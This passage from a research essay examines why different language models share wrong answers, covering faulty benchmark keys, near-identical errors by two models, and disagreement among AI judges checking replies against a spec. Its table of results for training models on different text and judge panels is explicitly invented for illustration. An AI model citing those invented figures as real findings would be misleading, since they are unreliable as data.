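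The pattern also appears outside law. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found correlated wrong answers across models, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found them in three sets of models, numbering 349, 71 and 20. In the 2025 study, more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so models' remaining mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve.

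Faulty tests could account for part of this, because wrong answer keys make accurate models in particular look as if they share errors. A review cited in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that between 2% and 42% of the questions in common benchmarks were invalid. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong for 50 of them. Two models that each know the true answer 95% of the time, and whose real mistakes are unrelated, will both give it on about 45 of those 50 and be marked wrong. They will both be wrong on only two or three of the other 950, so nearly all their shared "mistakes" are correct answers. If the models know the true answer only 60% of the time, they will both be marked wrong for giving it on about 18 questions, but they will both be wrong on about 152 of the other 950, so the faulty key matters much less.

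Tempting wrong options could also lead unrelated models to make the same mistake, as they do with students. But neither explanation seems enough for one pair of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. A common origin is the most natural explanation, and someone unaware of it would be misled if they treated the models' answers as independent evidence.

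Shared false beliefs matter for the graded skills because a model's confidence partly depends on how firmly it holds an answer. Models that share a false belief will probably also be overconfident on the same questions.

### Changing the judge or the data

To find out why models agree, researchers have to change one possible cause at a time and see whether a trait changes. Suppose they train four small models, two on one collection of text and two on another that overlaps with it as little as possible. Within each pair, one model gets its judge-based rewards from panel A and the other from panel B, whose members have different tastes from panel A's. All four models receive the same graded factual questions. The table gives invented results for three traits.

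| Trait | Text 1, panel A | Text 1, panel B | Text 2, panel A | Text 2, panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence where 70% of answers are right | 71% | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| Time metaphors that mention a river | 80% | 78% | 42% | 40% |
| Advised repayment of a $10,000 loan | $8,000 | $5,000 | $7,800 | $4,800 |

Changing the panel of judges moves the advised repayment by $3,000, while changing the text moves it by $200, so the advice depends mainly on the judges. For the metaphors, changing the text makes a difference of 38 points and changing the panel makes a difference of 2 points. Confidence hardly changes in either case and stays close to the true rate.

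A trait that stays the same isn't necessarily determined by facts, since something all four models share, such as the learning algorithm, could be keeping it constant. The researchers therefore also need to change the fact, which they could do by giving the models harder questions, on which only 50% of their answers are right. The models' confidence should then fall to about 50% if it tracks the facts, but stay near 70% if it comes from a shared habit. There is no similar test for the repayment, because nobody knows how to change the true answer, if there is one.

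Training models from scratch on two separate collections of text takes the most compute, and small models may not behave like large ones. Changing the judge takes less compute because it requires only the last stage of training. The one-sided training by Dierking and colleagues was close to this, and it quickly shifted the models' default answers.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check 5,000 replies against OpenAI's spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Any two judges gave the same verdict on only 68% to 77% of the replies. If a developer used these verdicts as a reward, replacing one judge with another would change the reward for roughly a quarter to a third of the replies. For example, one reply was a homeschooling plan that left out evolution and climate change. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omissions,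 while o3 approved the plan because it contained no false statements.
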